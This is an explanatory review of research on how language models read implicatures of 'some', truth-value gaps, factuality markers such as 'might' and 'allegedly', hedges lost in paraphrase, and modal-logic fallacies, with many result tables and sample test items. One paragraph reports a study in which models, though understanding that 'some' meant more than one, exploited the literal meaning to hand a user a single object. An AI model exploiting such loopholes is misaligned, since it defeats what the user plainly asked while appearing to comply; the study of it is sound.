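In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize when a speaker cancels an implicature. Their 271-item dataset, ImplicatureX, includes 46 sentences with "some" from recorded telephone conversations. In one, a speaker says that some places "really nail them for tax". The researchers ask the model whether it is true or false that some, but not all, places do so. They then present the remark again with a cancellation they added: "i think they all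 do that now".

A model recognised the implicature if it favoured "true" the first time, and recognised the cancellation if "true" became less probable the second time. The table gives the results for the 46 sentences. "Thinking" means the model reasoned before answering, for at most 512 tokens with Qwen 3.

| Model | Recognised "not all" | Recognised the cancellation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 72% | 72% |
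| Qwen 3 14B | 89% | 67% | 61% |
| Qwen 3 14B, thinking | 59% | 98% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 96% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking | 93% | 98% | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 89% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 67% | 91% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 83% | 93% | 80% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All four models in the table that ran both with and without thinking recognised fewer implicatures with it. The drop is only three sentences for GPT-5.4 and one for Qwen 3 32B, so only the larger drops for Qwen 3 14B and GPT-5.2 are much evidence of an effect.

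A model can score 100% on recognition without drawing any inference from the word "some". When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the speaker's remark and tested only prior knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still favoured "some, but not all" for all 46 items, which is a sensible guess because few things are true of all places. The measure of cancellation is also lenient. A fall in the probability of "true" from 99% to 98% would count, even though the model would still assign a high probability to what the speaker had just taken back.

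The 100% score for people doesn't mean that everyone always infers "not all". Five people rated how likely each interpretation was, and an item counted as recognised if their average rating was above zero after adjusting for each person's usual ratings. Participants had also practised on examples, where they had to try again if they gave a low rating to an implicature the speaker had not cancelled.

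### How thinking changes the reading

A later, larger study, *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), tested 40 open and seven closed reasoning models, varying only how much reasoning each model did before answering. In a typical item, the model reads a speaker's sentence, "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and must say whether the speaker believes that not all teenagers criticise Guy. "Yes" counts as the reading with the implicature and "no" as the literal one. The items for "or" work the same way, since "tea or coffee" suggests "not both".

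Thinking made 30 of the 40 open models read "some", "or" or both significantly more literally. Four models became less literal, five showed no clear change, and one shifted only when the answers were "yes" and "no". The table shows the percentage-point change in readings with the implicature from no thinking (or the lowest setting) to full thinking (or the highest).

| Model | "Some" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|
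| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 |
| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.5 | −20.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +16.7 | +7.2 |

The rises for "or" and GPT-5.4's rise for "some" are within the margin of error. The other rises for "some" exceed it, so although the shift towards literal readings is common, several of the newer models in the table don't show it for "some".

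Some of the exceptions may come from an answer bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered "yes" more often with thinking when Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence. When they reworded the question so that "no" was the answer with the implicature, its rate of implicature answers fell. GPT-5's "yes" rate without the sentence also rose, but a bias towards "yes" should have raised its rate of implicature answers to the original question, so it can't explain why that rate fell. The wording matters more for Qwen3-8B. With the reworded question, thinking raised its rate of implicature answers by 22.7 points, from near zero.

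Kou and colleagues therefore also used a format in which the model chooses whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false, given the first. Of the 24 models they ran on the full set this way, 21 became more literal with thinking on at least one of the two words. Becoming more literal in this format means giving more correct answers, because "not all" does not have to be true when "some" is.

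A similar problem affects part of the main test, which uses pairs from IMPPRES. One item gives the sentence "All teenagers criticize Guy" and asks whether the speaker believes "Some teenagers criticize Guy" to be false. IMPPRES labels "yes" as the answer that reflects the implicature. A model that answers "no" after thinking has hardly misunderstood the speaker, so the measured shift probably overstates how often thinking leads a model away from what people mean.

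To find out where the reading changes, the researchers cut off the models' written reasoning at various points and forced an answer. On 300 items with "some", Qwen3-8B chose the implicature 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens and 1% at the end. In two thirds of its reasoning texts, it chose the implicature after at least one early cut but gave the literal answer at the end. In most of the rest, it gave the literal answer after every cut. The larger Qwen3-32B showed the later fall but not the early rise. Kou and colleagues conclude that the models first consider the everyday reading and then reject it when they check what strictly follows. The forced answers fit this account, but cutting off the text is an intervention, and the answers don't show what the model would have concluded internally at that point.

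Reasoning can improve how models handle other kinds of implied meaning. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers, such as replying "I've been so bored at work" when asked about wanting a new challenge. Working out that this means "yes" requires knowledge of the situation, and the reply's literal meaning doesn't offer a competing answer.

### When only some of the patients improved

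Reports often omit a quantifier where the facts call for one, as in "the patients improved". If only three of five patients improved, "all the patients improved" is false and "not all the patients improved" is true. But many speakers find both "the patients improved" and "the patients didn't improve" neither true nor false, which semanticists call a truth-value gap.

In *Neither True nor False*, Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models for this gap with 1,000 items, which combined 100 situations with ten conditions. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, had seven to nine billion parameters, and could answer "true", "false" or "neither". They were nearly perfect on sentences with "all" and "not all". In the mixed situations, however, they answered "neither" to 40% of the positive sentences with "the" and only 8% of the negative ones. On average, they answered "neither"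 to both the positive and the negative sentence in 5% of situations, and the best model, Gemma 2, did so in 15%. Four of the seven most often called both sentences false.

Prompting had inconsistent effects. When the researchers explained the rule about "the patients", Yi-1.5 recognised the gap in 56% of situations, up from 1%. But with the same explanation, Llama 3.1 called both sentences false in 99% of situations, up from 54%. With chain-of-thought prompts, no model recognised the gap in more than 3% of situations.

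In a mixed group, both sentences can be false without contradiction if "the patients improved" means that all of them did and "the patients didn't improve" means that none did. The models' explanations often restated the sentences this way. When the models called the positive sentence false, 92% of their explanations restated it with "all" or a similar word. People who can only accept or reject a sentence respond similarly, and an earlier experiment classified 23 of 25 adults as rejecting both. Given a third option, adults often choose "neither", so the models' answers differ from common judgments, but they aren't logically inconsistent. The practical danger is that a fact-checking system could label "the patients improved" as false without mentioning that most of them did.

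Another of the ten conditions tested the implicature of "some". The model read that every heart on a card was red, then judged the sentence "Some of the hearts were red". With the basic prompt, all seven models answered "true" to all 100 items, so the implicature rate was zero. The prompt included instructions to act as a "strict logician" and avoid common-sense assumptions, and no speaker was involved. "True" was therefore the correct answer under those instructions, and the result doesn't show that the models can't infer "not all" in conversation. With chain-of-thought prompts, Llama 3.1 gave a different answer in 15% of cases. This effect is small, but it is in the opposite direction to the one Kou and colleagues found in most reasoning models.

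### Is the literal reading a mistake?

One argument for using logic as the standard is that speakers can cancel an implicature, so it is not a safe basis for a proof, a contract or an irreversible decision. A careful engineer who reads in a log that some of the backups are damaged will not assume that the rest are intact. The literal reading also doesn't depend on the speaker, so test designers can assign one gold label without guessing at anyone's knowledge or motives.

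The case for following ordinary usage is that users choose their words expecting listeners to draw the usual conclusions. A colleague who has read all the test results and says "some of the tests failed" means that others passed. Kou and colleagues use this example to show what can go wrong if thinking leads an assistant to allow that all of them failed. An assistant that reports this as "at least one test failed, and possibly all" says nothing false but loses information the colleague meant to give.

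Human behaviour doesn't settle the matter, because people's responses vary with context and task. Children accept sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals" more often than adults do. Adults who reject them take longer to respond, and they reject them less often under time pressure, although researchers disagree about what this implies for how people process "some". If people need effort to draw the implicature, more thinking should produce it more often, but most of the open models produced it less often when they did more thinking.

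Whether a model should infer "not all" from "some" depends on the question. The inference is a mistake if the question is what must be true, but "not all" is the better answer if the question is what an informed and cooperative speaker meant. A good listener should be able to switch between the literal and implied readings. Kou and colleagues tested this with short scenarios in which the speaker either had or hadn't checked every object. A panel of annotators with doctoral-level training reviewed 24 of the scenarios. They judged "some" misleading in all twelve where the speaker had checked every object and all of them fitted the description, and acceptable in all twelve where the speaker hadn't checked them all.

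Most models made little use of this difference. With thinking, Qwen3-32B's readings differed by only 4 percentage points between the two kinds of speaker. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 84 points at low effort, close to the panel's judgments, but shrank to 62.5 at high effort. A small gap is better evidence of a weakness than the overall rate of literal readings, because these scenarios specify what the speaker knows, while the ordinary items leave it open.

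A model may also understand the ordinary meaning of "some" but act on the literal one. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) told models to keep as many objects as possible, such as gold rings, but to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of them. In 318 of 480 trials, Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also tended to give one, even when it had 10,000. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, both models always answered "more than one", which rules out a simple misunderstanding of the word. The loophole relies on "some" being literally true of a single object, so it concerns the lower end of the scale rather than "not all".

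## From "could have happened" to "happened"

Someone who reads "the tests may have failed" as "the tests failed" may report a failure that never occurred. This is a mistake about event factuality, which is whether a text presents an event as having happened, not having happened, or uncertain. Factuality in this sense depends on the text and not on whether the event happened, so a newspaper can present an event as a fact and be wrong.

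### What blocks the inference

A speaker who says "Ann left" presents her leaving as a fact. Several kinds of expression let the speaker mention her leaving without claiming either that she left or that she stayed. *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction* (Bijl de Vroe, Guillou and colleagues, 2021) lists such expressions for a program that extracts events from news reports. A program that ignored them would record attacks and election wins that never happened. The table is based on the paper's categories.

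| Expression | Example | Does it follow that Ann left? |
|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | Ann may have left. | no |
| Adverb of uncertainty | Ann allegedly left. | no |
| Verb of speech or belief | Ben believes that Ann left. | no |
| Conditional | If Ann left, the office is empty. | no |
| Counterfactual conditional | Had Ann left, the office would be empty. | no |

For each of these sentences, the strict label for "Ann left" is "neutral", even for the last one, which usually suggests that she stayed. A doctor can offer the sentence "If the patient had taken arsenic, he would have exactly the symptoms he has now" as evidence that the patient took arsenic.

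Grammar alone doesn't show whether a verb blocks the inference. "Ben believed that Ann had left" doesn't establish whether she left, but "Ben realised that Ann had left" implies that she did. Rudinger, White and Van Durme (2018), in *Neural models of factuality*, point out that even the same verb can have different implications depending on what follows it. "Jo forgot that Bo left" implies that Bo left, whereas "Jo forgot to leave" implies that Jo did not.

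Bijl de Vroe and colleagues compiled 530 such phrases and gave many of them a strength, from "definitely" to "definitely not". They note that the right strength depends on context, since "could win the lottery" and "could have breakfast" contain the same modal, but having breakfast is much more likely. Under the strict definition of entailment, "could" does not entail that either event happens.

### "Managed to", "was able to" and "could have"

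Some expressions resemble modals but indicate whether the event happened. "Ann managed to leave" entails that she left, and adds that it took some effort. "Ann did not manage to leave" entails that she didn't. Ordinary readers agree. Rudinger and colleagues used ratings from −3 (confident that the event had not happened) to 3 (confident that it had). Events after "manage to" averaged 2.78, compared with −0.24 after "try to" and −2.49 after "hope to".

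"Was able to" only sometimes implies that the event happened. "Ann was able to leave early yesterday" normally implies that she left early, which linguists call an actuality entailment. But "the lift was able to carry ten people" doesn't imply that it ever did, because it describes a general ability rather than a single occasion. French uses different verb forms for the two, so "elle a pu partir" implies that she left, while "elle pouvait partir" does not. English uses "was able to" for both, so a test item needs enough context to show which is meant.

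"Could" is more contentious when it expresses past ability. It usually describes a general ability, as in "Ann could swim at five". Many speakers find it odd for a single success, and would say "Ann was able to open the stuck door" rather than "Ann could open the stuck door". With verbs of perception, however, "could" does seem to imply that the event happened, since "Ann could hear the sirens" normally means that she heard them. Linguists disagree about whether this inference comes from the meaning of "could" or from what listeners know about hearing. A fair test would leave such sentences out or accept more than one answer.

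"Could have" often suggests that the event did not happen. If "Ann could have left" means that she had the opportunity, a listener will probably conclude that she stayed. This conclusion is an implicature, like the step from "some" to "not all", and the speaker can withdraw it by adding "and for all I know, she did". The strict label for the hypothesis "Ann left" is therefore "neutral". An annotator thinking of the missed opportunity may choose "contradiction", but "entailment" is wrong on either reading.

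### Factuality models before chatbots

To train models that predict factuality, Rudinger and colleagues collected ratings for 27,289 events in blogs, emails, reviews and other web texts. Online workers judged whether, according to the writer, each event had already happened or was happening, and said how confident they were. In the part of the data used for analysis, events with no modal or negation had an average rating of 1.00, compared with −0.38 for events after "may", −1.03 after "could" and −1.25 after "might".

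Workers had instructions to count future events as not having happened, so events after "will" scored −1.88, even lower than those after "could" and "might". The negative averages for "could" and "might" therefore don't mean that readers took these words as denials. The averages for "may", "could" and "might" also come from only 14, 20 and 6 events.

The researchers trained LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to predict the ratings. One of their main models had an average error of 0.97 points after "could" and 0.66 after "might", compared with 0.93 without a modal or negation. A small network trained on such ratings could therefore learn roughly how these modals affect readers' judgments.

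Models had more trouble with context. Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, fine-tuned BERT on seven factuality datasets and got good overall results, including the best scores yet reported on two of them. But BERT often made similar predictions for a verb whenever it appeared in the same construction. In one example, the speaker was convinced that some people would turn up at a house in Soho, "but it appears I was mistaken". Readers rated the event −2, but BERT predicted 0.98, close to its predictions for other sentences with "convinced". It had evidently learned what usually follows from "convinced" and did not account for the explicit correction.

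BERT also learned that "I don't think it will rain" usually means "I think it won't", and it predicted that the event had not happened even where this pattern is misleading, such as in a question about what another person thinks. When BERT was trained on four of the datasets and tested on two others, its predictions correlated with the ratings at only about 0.6, compared with almost 0.9 when the training data included examples from those two.

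Some of BERT's apparent errors reflect a disagreement between trained annotators and ordinary readers. In FactBank, a factuality dataset of news text, the annotators marked events reported with "said" as uncertain because people can say false things, but ordinary readers often treat such events as facts. According to Jiang and de Marneffe, 44% of BERT's errors on FactBank were reported events that it predicted to be factual. Many of these predictions would count as correct if ordinary readers set the labels.

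### Dropping the "allegedly"

Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, tested chat models on sentences where one adverb was the only sign of uncertainty. They added each of nine adverbs, including "allegedly", "reportedly" and "probably", to 100 sentences based on web text, making 900 premises. Each hypothesis was its premise without the adverb. "These persons were allegedly inhabiting the home" does not entail that they were inhabiting it, so the correct label was always "neutral".

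The study covered three other kinds of inference:

- It took 200 pairs from MED, the monotonicity test described earlier, half of them entailments and half neutral.
- It included pairs in which "someone" or "something" replaces a more specific phrase. If Sam violated the school's jewellery policy, Sam violated something.
- It put the premises of these pairs after expressions such as "I hope" and "I think", which makes the correct label "neutral".

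The models were from 2022 and 2023 and answered in one word. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its second row gives the correct label. "Someone" stands for both "someone" and "something".

| | Adverb dropped | MED | MED | "Someone" | "Someone" after "I hope" etc. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | neutral | entailment | neutral | entailment | neutral |
| People | 100 | 89 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
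| LLaMA 2 70B | 9 | 36 | 35 | 31 | 65 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 5 | 25 | 28 | 39 | 41 |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 9 | 43 | 42 | 53 | 40 |
| ChatGPT, June 2023 | 19 | 21 | 37 | 9 | 49 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 70 | 39 | 88 | 84 | 45 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 38 | 70 | 56 | 100 | 3 |

The first three models in the table labelled all 900 adverb pairs, while the other models and the human annotators labelled only 100. On these pairs, the models mostly erred by treating the uncertain event as a fact. LLaMA 2 chose "entailment" for 90% of the pairs and the March version of ChatGPT for 80%. The June version of ChatGPT instead chose "contradiction" for 47%, which treats an event that "allegedly" happened as one that did not happen.

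The correct label is the same throughout each column, so a model that always answered "neutral" would score 100% on the adverbs. This makes the gap between the two GPT-4 versions hard to interpret. The March version did much better on the adverbs and on the neutral MED pairs, but much worse on the MED pairs that are entailments. The two versions scored almost the same when averaged over both kinds of MED pair, at 63.5% and 63%. The March version may have handled "allegedly" better, or it may just have been more likely to answer "neutral".

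The last two columns show the opposite bias in the June version. It got every "someone" pair right, but it also chose "entailment" 97% of the time when the premise began with an expression such as "I hope". Its perfect score on the simpler pairs is therefore weak evidence that it accounted for how the premise presented the event.

The March version of ChatGPT also failed to distinguish verbs that preserve the inference from verbs that block it. It chose "entailment" for 53% of the plain "someone" pairs. This rose to 72% after expressions that preserve the inference, such as "she realized", but it also rose to 57% after expressions that block it, such as "I hope".

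The prompt defined "neutral" as "you can't tell if it's true or false". Three annotators, given the same choice of labels, labelled each of 100 adverb pairs, and the majority chose "neutral" every time. Some NLI tests use a looser definition of entailment, under which "entailment" could be acceptable for "probably" and "presumably" because they imply that the event is likely. That argument is weaker for "allegedly" and "purportedly", which don't imply that it is.

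Basmov and colleagues then asked the March version of ChatGPT to think step by step, which mainly replaced one answer bias with another in this early model. Accuracy rose from 9% to 47% on the adverbs and from 40% to 99% on the "someone" pairs after expressions such as "I hope". But it fell from 53% to 7% on the plain "someone" pairs, because the model now answered "neutral" to nearly all of them. In the 55 explanations the researchers read, the model sometimes mentioned an expression such as "I hope" but never based its answer on it.

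### What did the Zogloxians fight for?

For the second study, *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024), Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty chose 50 simple questions that ChatGPT could answer from memory, such as what Mary Wollstonecraft fought for. They turned each answer into a one-sentence text, then replaced the real people and things with invented ones. When asked what the Zogloxians fought for, a model that has read "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights" should answer "women's rights". If the text is "The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights", the model should answer "None", because the text doesn't say what they fought for.

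Invented names matter because a model's stored knowledge can produce or prevent an answer regardless of how well the model reads.

| Text | Effect of stored knowledge |
|---|---|
| Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for women's rights. | The model knows that she did, so it may answer "women's rights" even if it understands "might". |
| Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for immigrants' rights. | The model may say "None" because the text conflicts with what it knows, even if it ignores "might". |
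| The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | The model knows nothing about the Zogloxians, so its answer has to come from the text. |

The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. With invented names, all of them were nearly perfect on plain statements, and all except Mixtral handled "did not" fairly well. Every model scored much lower when the text contained a conditional or a modal verb, especially a modal verb. In about 95% of ChatGPT's errors on all the altered texts, including those with "not" and "unlikely", it answered as if the text were a plain statement.

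Known facts changed the results as expected. Models declined to answer less often, and so scored lower, when the qualified statement was true in reality. When it conflicted with reality, all except LLaMA 2 mostly scored higher on modals and conditionals than with invented names. The researchers think the conflict itself raised these scores by making the models more likely to say "None", whether or not they had understood the modal. LLaMA 2 more often gave the real answer from memory, which counted as wrong. The other models sometimes did this too. When one text said that the Deutsche Mark "may be" Germany's currency, a model answered "Euro".

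GPT-4 (with one of its two prompts), LLaMA 2 and Mixtral almost always followed the text when a plain statement contradicted their knowledge, but that knowledge affected their answers when the statement contained a modal or a conditional.

With 50 items per condition, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The drop on modals is too large to be due to chance, but small differences between models or prompts may be due to chance. All the items came from the same 50 simple questions, so the results might differ for longer texts with several events.

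The correct answer to every question about an altered text was "None", so a model that always declined would get them all right. It would fail on the plain statements, where the tested models did well, so a general habit of answering or declining can't explain the whole pattern. A better control would have paired the modal texts with questions they do answer, such as what the Zogloxians might have fought for. Basmov and colleagues deliberately left such questions out because they wanted texts that gave no answer. Without such questions, we can't tell whether a model that says "None" has understood the modal or merely treats any text with "might" as useless.

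The wording of the question is a more serious problem. "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" assumes that they fought for something, and the text offers only one candidate. The prompt for LLaMA 2 and Mixtral asked for the words that "best" answer the question, and the GPT prompts asked for the shortest possible answer. A helpful person might reply "possibly women's rights", but the format had no place for "possibly". A version that accepted replies in any form showed the same trends, but no people were tested. Some of the errors may therefore be cooperative guesses rather than failures to understand "might".

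One attempted remedy supports this interpretation. The researchers first told the models to ignore their own knowledge and rely only on the text, which raised most scores. They then asked each model whether the text contained evidence for the answer it had just given, and changed the answer to "None" if the model said no. This helped most models further, which suggests that they could sometimes recognise the missing evidence when asked directly. Combining the instruction with step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 but hurt Mixtral. Modals and conditionals remained harder than plain and negated statements with every method.

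### Reasoning models on news events

By early 2025, reasoning models could match older systems trained specifically to judge factuality. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested seven models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, on sentences from FactBank. For each event, the models had to identify whose view the sentence expressed and how certain that source was. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the phasing out is true according to the company but uncertain according to the author.

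When a separate program supplied the events, o1 had an F1 score (which penalises both missing and wrong annotations) of 78.9 out of 100 on the author's view. The best fine-tuned system had scored 76.6. But on the views of people and organisations mentioned in the text, R1 scored highest, with only 25.3.

That low score is weak evidence about whether R1 turns possible events into actual ones. Most of the 326 errors that the researchers counted were of other kinds, such as naming the wrong source or disagreeing with FactBank about what counts as an event. Only 53 were errors in the factuality label. These did include the mistake discussed here, in which the model might conclude from "Mary offered to buy an apple" that she bought it or probably did. None of the models in this study was given the questions about the Zogloxians, so the sharp drop on modals in 2024 remains a finding about models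 from 2023.

### Hedges that disappear in rewriting

A model can also drop uncertainty when it is paraphrasing a text rather than answering a question. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, give the example of a sentence from a radiology report that mentioned lung disease as one possible explanation for what an X-ray showed. Qwen3 8B's paraphrase attributed the finding to the disease. A doctor who relied on the paraphrase might treat a condition that the patient doesn't have.

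The researchers had models rewrite 397 single-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compared each rewrite with its source, with the two unlabeled, and judged whether one sounded more certain. The table shows the results for the largest model tested from each of three companies. The "less certain" figures are the total share of changes minus the share of increases.

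| Model | News version of a scientific finding: more certain | Less certain | Paraphrase of a radiology sentence: more certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

All three models raised the certainty of the radiology sentences more often than they lowered it. They differed on the scientific findings, where GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them. The bias towards certainty is therefore common but not universal, even among models from the same year.

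Some of the increases counted in these percentages are slight, such as a stronger verb, and don't turn a possibility into a fact. People often disagree about these slight differences, and agreement among the 129 people who judged a sample of the pairs was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model's judgments were closer to the average human judgment than a typical individual's were, so the overall direction is more trustworthy than any single judgment. Some changes may also come from the conventions of news writing, but by the same measure, only 24% of the sentences in human-written news about the findings differed in certainty from the source.

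Repeated rewriting can make the problem worse. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased a radiology sentence and then kept paraphrasing its own output, the share of versions more certain than the original rose from 20% after the first round to 40% after the fifth. The same could happen when one system summarises another's summary.

Certainty changed less in longer texts. When five mostly smaller models rewrote or summarised whole documents, certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims from scientific abstracts and in 2% to 5% of the sentences from radiology reports. In the abstracts, increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary, because they had not checked this version of their method against human judgments.

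Hedges in speech may be especially easy to lose. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos tended to contain fewer conversational hedges than the transcripts, and an increase in formal hedges did not make up for the loss. *SciZoom* (2026) reports a similar decline in machine-learning abstracts, where words such as "may", "might" and "could" became about 23% less frequent after language models came into wide use. This is only a correlation, and authors may have started writing more confidently for other reasons.

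Instructions helped somewhat. When Belem and colleagues told five models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original level of certainty, the share of news versions with altered certainty fell from 64% to 42%, and the share of paraphrases fell from 51% to 40%. With the instruction about certainty, increases and decreases became about equally common, but individual rewrites were still unreliable, since about two in five sounded more or less certain than the source.

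## Reasoning with "might", "must" and "probably"

A reader who never mistakes "might have left" for "left" can still make errors when combining several uncertain statements. For example, someone who has lost a set of keys may be right that either floor of the house is a possible place for them, but wrong to conclude that they could be on both floors at once. Whether such an inference is valid depends only on words like "might", "must", "and", "or" and "not". Logicians agree about many of these inferences, so it is often easier to tell when a model gets one wrong than when it misreads "allegedly" or "could have".

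### Two fallacies that almost every model accepted

Holliday and colleagues tested each inference pattern with 20 examples, one written by hand and 19 produced with help from language models. They also made 20 versions with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", which no model could judge from knowledge of the world. The rates of "yes" answers to the ordinary and invented versions had a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that the models were responding more to the form of the sentences than to their content.

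The overall scores cover only patterns whose validity logicians don't dispute, and guessing would score 50%. Llama 3.1 405B did best of the 29 models when answering directly, with 89.5%. GPT-4 Turbo followed with 87.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 85.3%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored at most 57%. Chain-of-thought prompts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score to 91.5% and Claude 3 Opus's from 74.0% to 89.8%.

These totals are a poor measure of how well the models handle modals. About three quarters of the scored items contain no modal and test "if" or a plain "or". Half of the rest only require swapping "might not" for "not must", which the models generally did correctly. The other half test two fallacies, and almost all the models accepted both, including those with the best totals. A model that accepted both fallacies every time and made no other mistake would still score about 87%.

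The example of the keys shows why both inferences are invalid. If the owner knows only that the keys are somewhere in a two-storey house, there are two possible worlds, one with the keys upstairs and one with them downstairs.

| Statement | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The keys are upstairs. | true | false |
| The keys are downstairs. | false | true |
| The keys are upstairs and downstairs. | false | false |
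| The keys are upstairs or downstairs. | true | true |

One fallacy is to infer "the keys might be both upstairs and downstairs" from "the keys might be upstairs and they might be downstairs". The premise is true because the keys are upstairs in world 1 and downstairs in world 2, but the conclusion is false because they aren't in both places in either world. Similarly, if some blocks are red and some are blue, it doesn't follow that any block is both.

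The other fallacy is to infer "they must be upstairs or they must be downstairs" from "they must be upstairs or downstairs". The premise is true, because the last row of the table is true in both worlds. But they are upstairs only in world 1 and downstairs only in world 2, so neither "they must be upstairs" nor "they must be downstairs" is true, and the conclusion is false. In the same way, every block can be red or blue without all of them being red or all of them being blue.

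The test's leading example, an envelope that might be upstairs and might be under a bed, is less clear-cut because both could be true at once. A reader who knows nothing else about the house may say "yes" because there could be a bed upstairs. The inference is still invalid, since the only bed may be downstairs, but two incompatible places would have made a better item. In the other fallacy, a hurried reader may take "it must be upstairs or it must be under a bed" as a clumsy repetition of the premise. Holliday and colleagues took their correct answers from the literature on logic and semantics and tested no people, so we don't know how many people would make the same mistakes.

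Newer models have done better on a simpler fallacy related to the second one. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) included the step from "it must be raining or snowing" to "it must be raining". Reasoning models such as gpt-oss-120b were nearly perfect on patterns like this one, where logic and everyday judgment agree. But this conclusion is easier to reject because it picks one of two possibilities for no reason, so the result doesn't show that reasoning models would also reject the two fallacies from 2024.

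### Three answers that cannot all be right

Holliday and colleagues also found errors that can be identified without knowing the correct answer. The table shows three inferences of the kind they tested, with a new example, and the answers the GPT-4 models tended to give.

| Premises | Conclusion | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Either Ann is in her office or she must be in the archive. It is not true that she must be in the archive. | Ann is in her office. | yes |
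| Ann might not be in the archive. | It is not true that she must be in the archive. | yes |
| Either Ann is in her office or she must be in the archive. Ann might not be in the archive. | Ann is in her office. | no |

Anyone who gives the two "yes" answers is committed to the inference in the last row. The middle row lets us infer "it is not true that she must be in the archive" from "Ann might not be in the archive". The top row then lets us combine that result with the "either … or" sentence to infer "Ann is in her office". At least one of the three answers is therefore wrong, as long as "must" keeps the same meaning throughout.

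The GPT-4 models contradicted themselves in this way both when answering directly and when given chain-of-thought prompts. The researchers had asked the three questions in separate conversations, so they tested whether this was the cause by asking them all in one. Leading models were still inconsistent much of the time, and how often depended on the order of the questions. Many models made the same kind of mistake when "if … then" replaced "either … or".

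A consistency test is useful here because philosophers disagree about the top row. By the simple truth conditions for "must", the inference is valid, because ruling out one half of an "either … or" sentence leaves the other. But if a colleague knows only that Ann is in one of the two rooms, it seems right for the colleague to say "either she's in her office or she must be in the archive", and also to deny that she must be in the archive, since she might be in her office. Yet the colleague doesn't know whether she is in her office. Philosophers could defend a model that accepts all three inferences or only the middle one, but nobody could defend the mixture in the table.

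Holliday and colleagues suggest that the models overgeneralise the pattern "A or B; not B; therefore A", which is valid for ordinary sentences. The top row fits this pattern exactly, but the bottom row has "might not" where the pattern requires "not". A model that judges by form would therefore accept the top inference and reject the bottom one.

### Inferences that speakers accept and standard logic rejects

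Ordinary judgments also differ from logic when "or" follows "might". If someone says "John might clean his room or go to the lecture", most listeners conclude that each is possible. On the standard account, the sentence is true even if cleaning is impossible, because one possible world where John goes to the lecture is enough. Linguists call this inference free choice and don't agree on how to explain it.

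Holliday and colleagues left free choice out of their accuracy scores for this reason. Many of the models they tested accepted that "John might clean his room or go to the lecture" implies that he might do either one, but rejected the inference when the speaker repeats "he might" after "or". Some semanticists defend this distinction. However, most of the models also accepted that the two sentences are equivalent, which is hard to reconcile with accepting the inference from only one of them.

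Ozeki and colleagues gave each pattern two labels, one for standard logic and one for everyday acceptability. Their 200 items cover ten patterns, including these:

| Inference | Standard logic | Everyday label |
|---|---|---|
| It might be raining or snowing, so it might be raining. | invalid | acceptable |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining. | invalid | acceptable |
| You are obliged to tell the truth, so you are obliged to tell the truth or lie. | valid | unacceptable |

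The middle row is the modal version of the step from "some" to "not all". A speaker who knew it must be raining would normally say so, so "might" suggests "might not". The last row is valid because every world where you tell the truth is also one where you tell the truth or lie. The conclusion sounds absurd because it suggests that lying would fulfil the obligation.

Models agreed with the everyday label fairly often on the first of these inferences, but less than half the time on the other two. Non-reasoning models with a chain-of-thought prompt often agreed with the everyday labels more than reasoning models did, even when both came from the same base model. Most models followed strict formal logic almost completely when asked to. All the models shifted towards everyday intuition when asked for it, but the answers from gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b still matched formal logic about as often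 as they matched the everyday labels.

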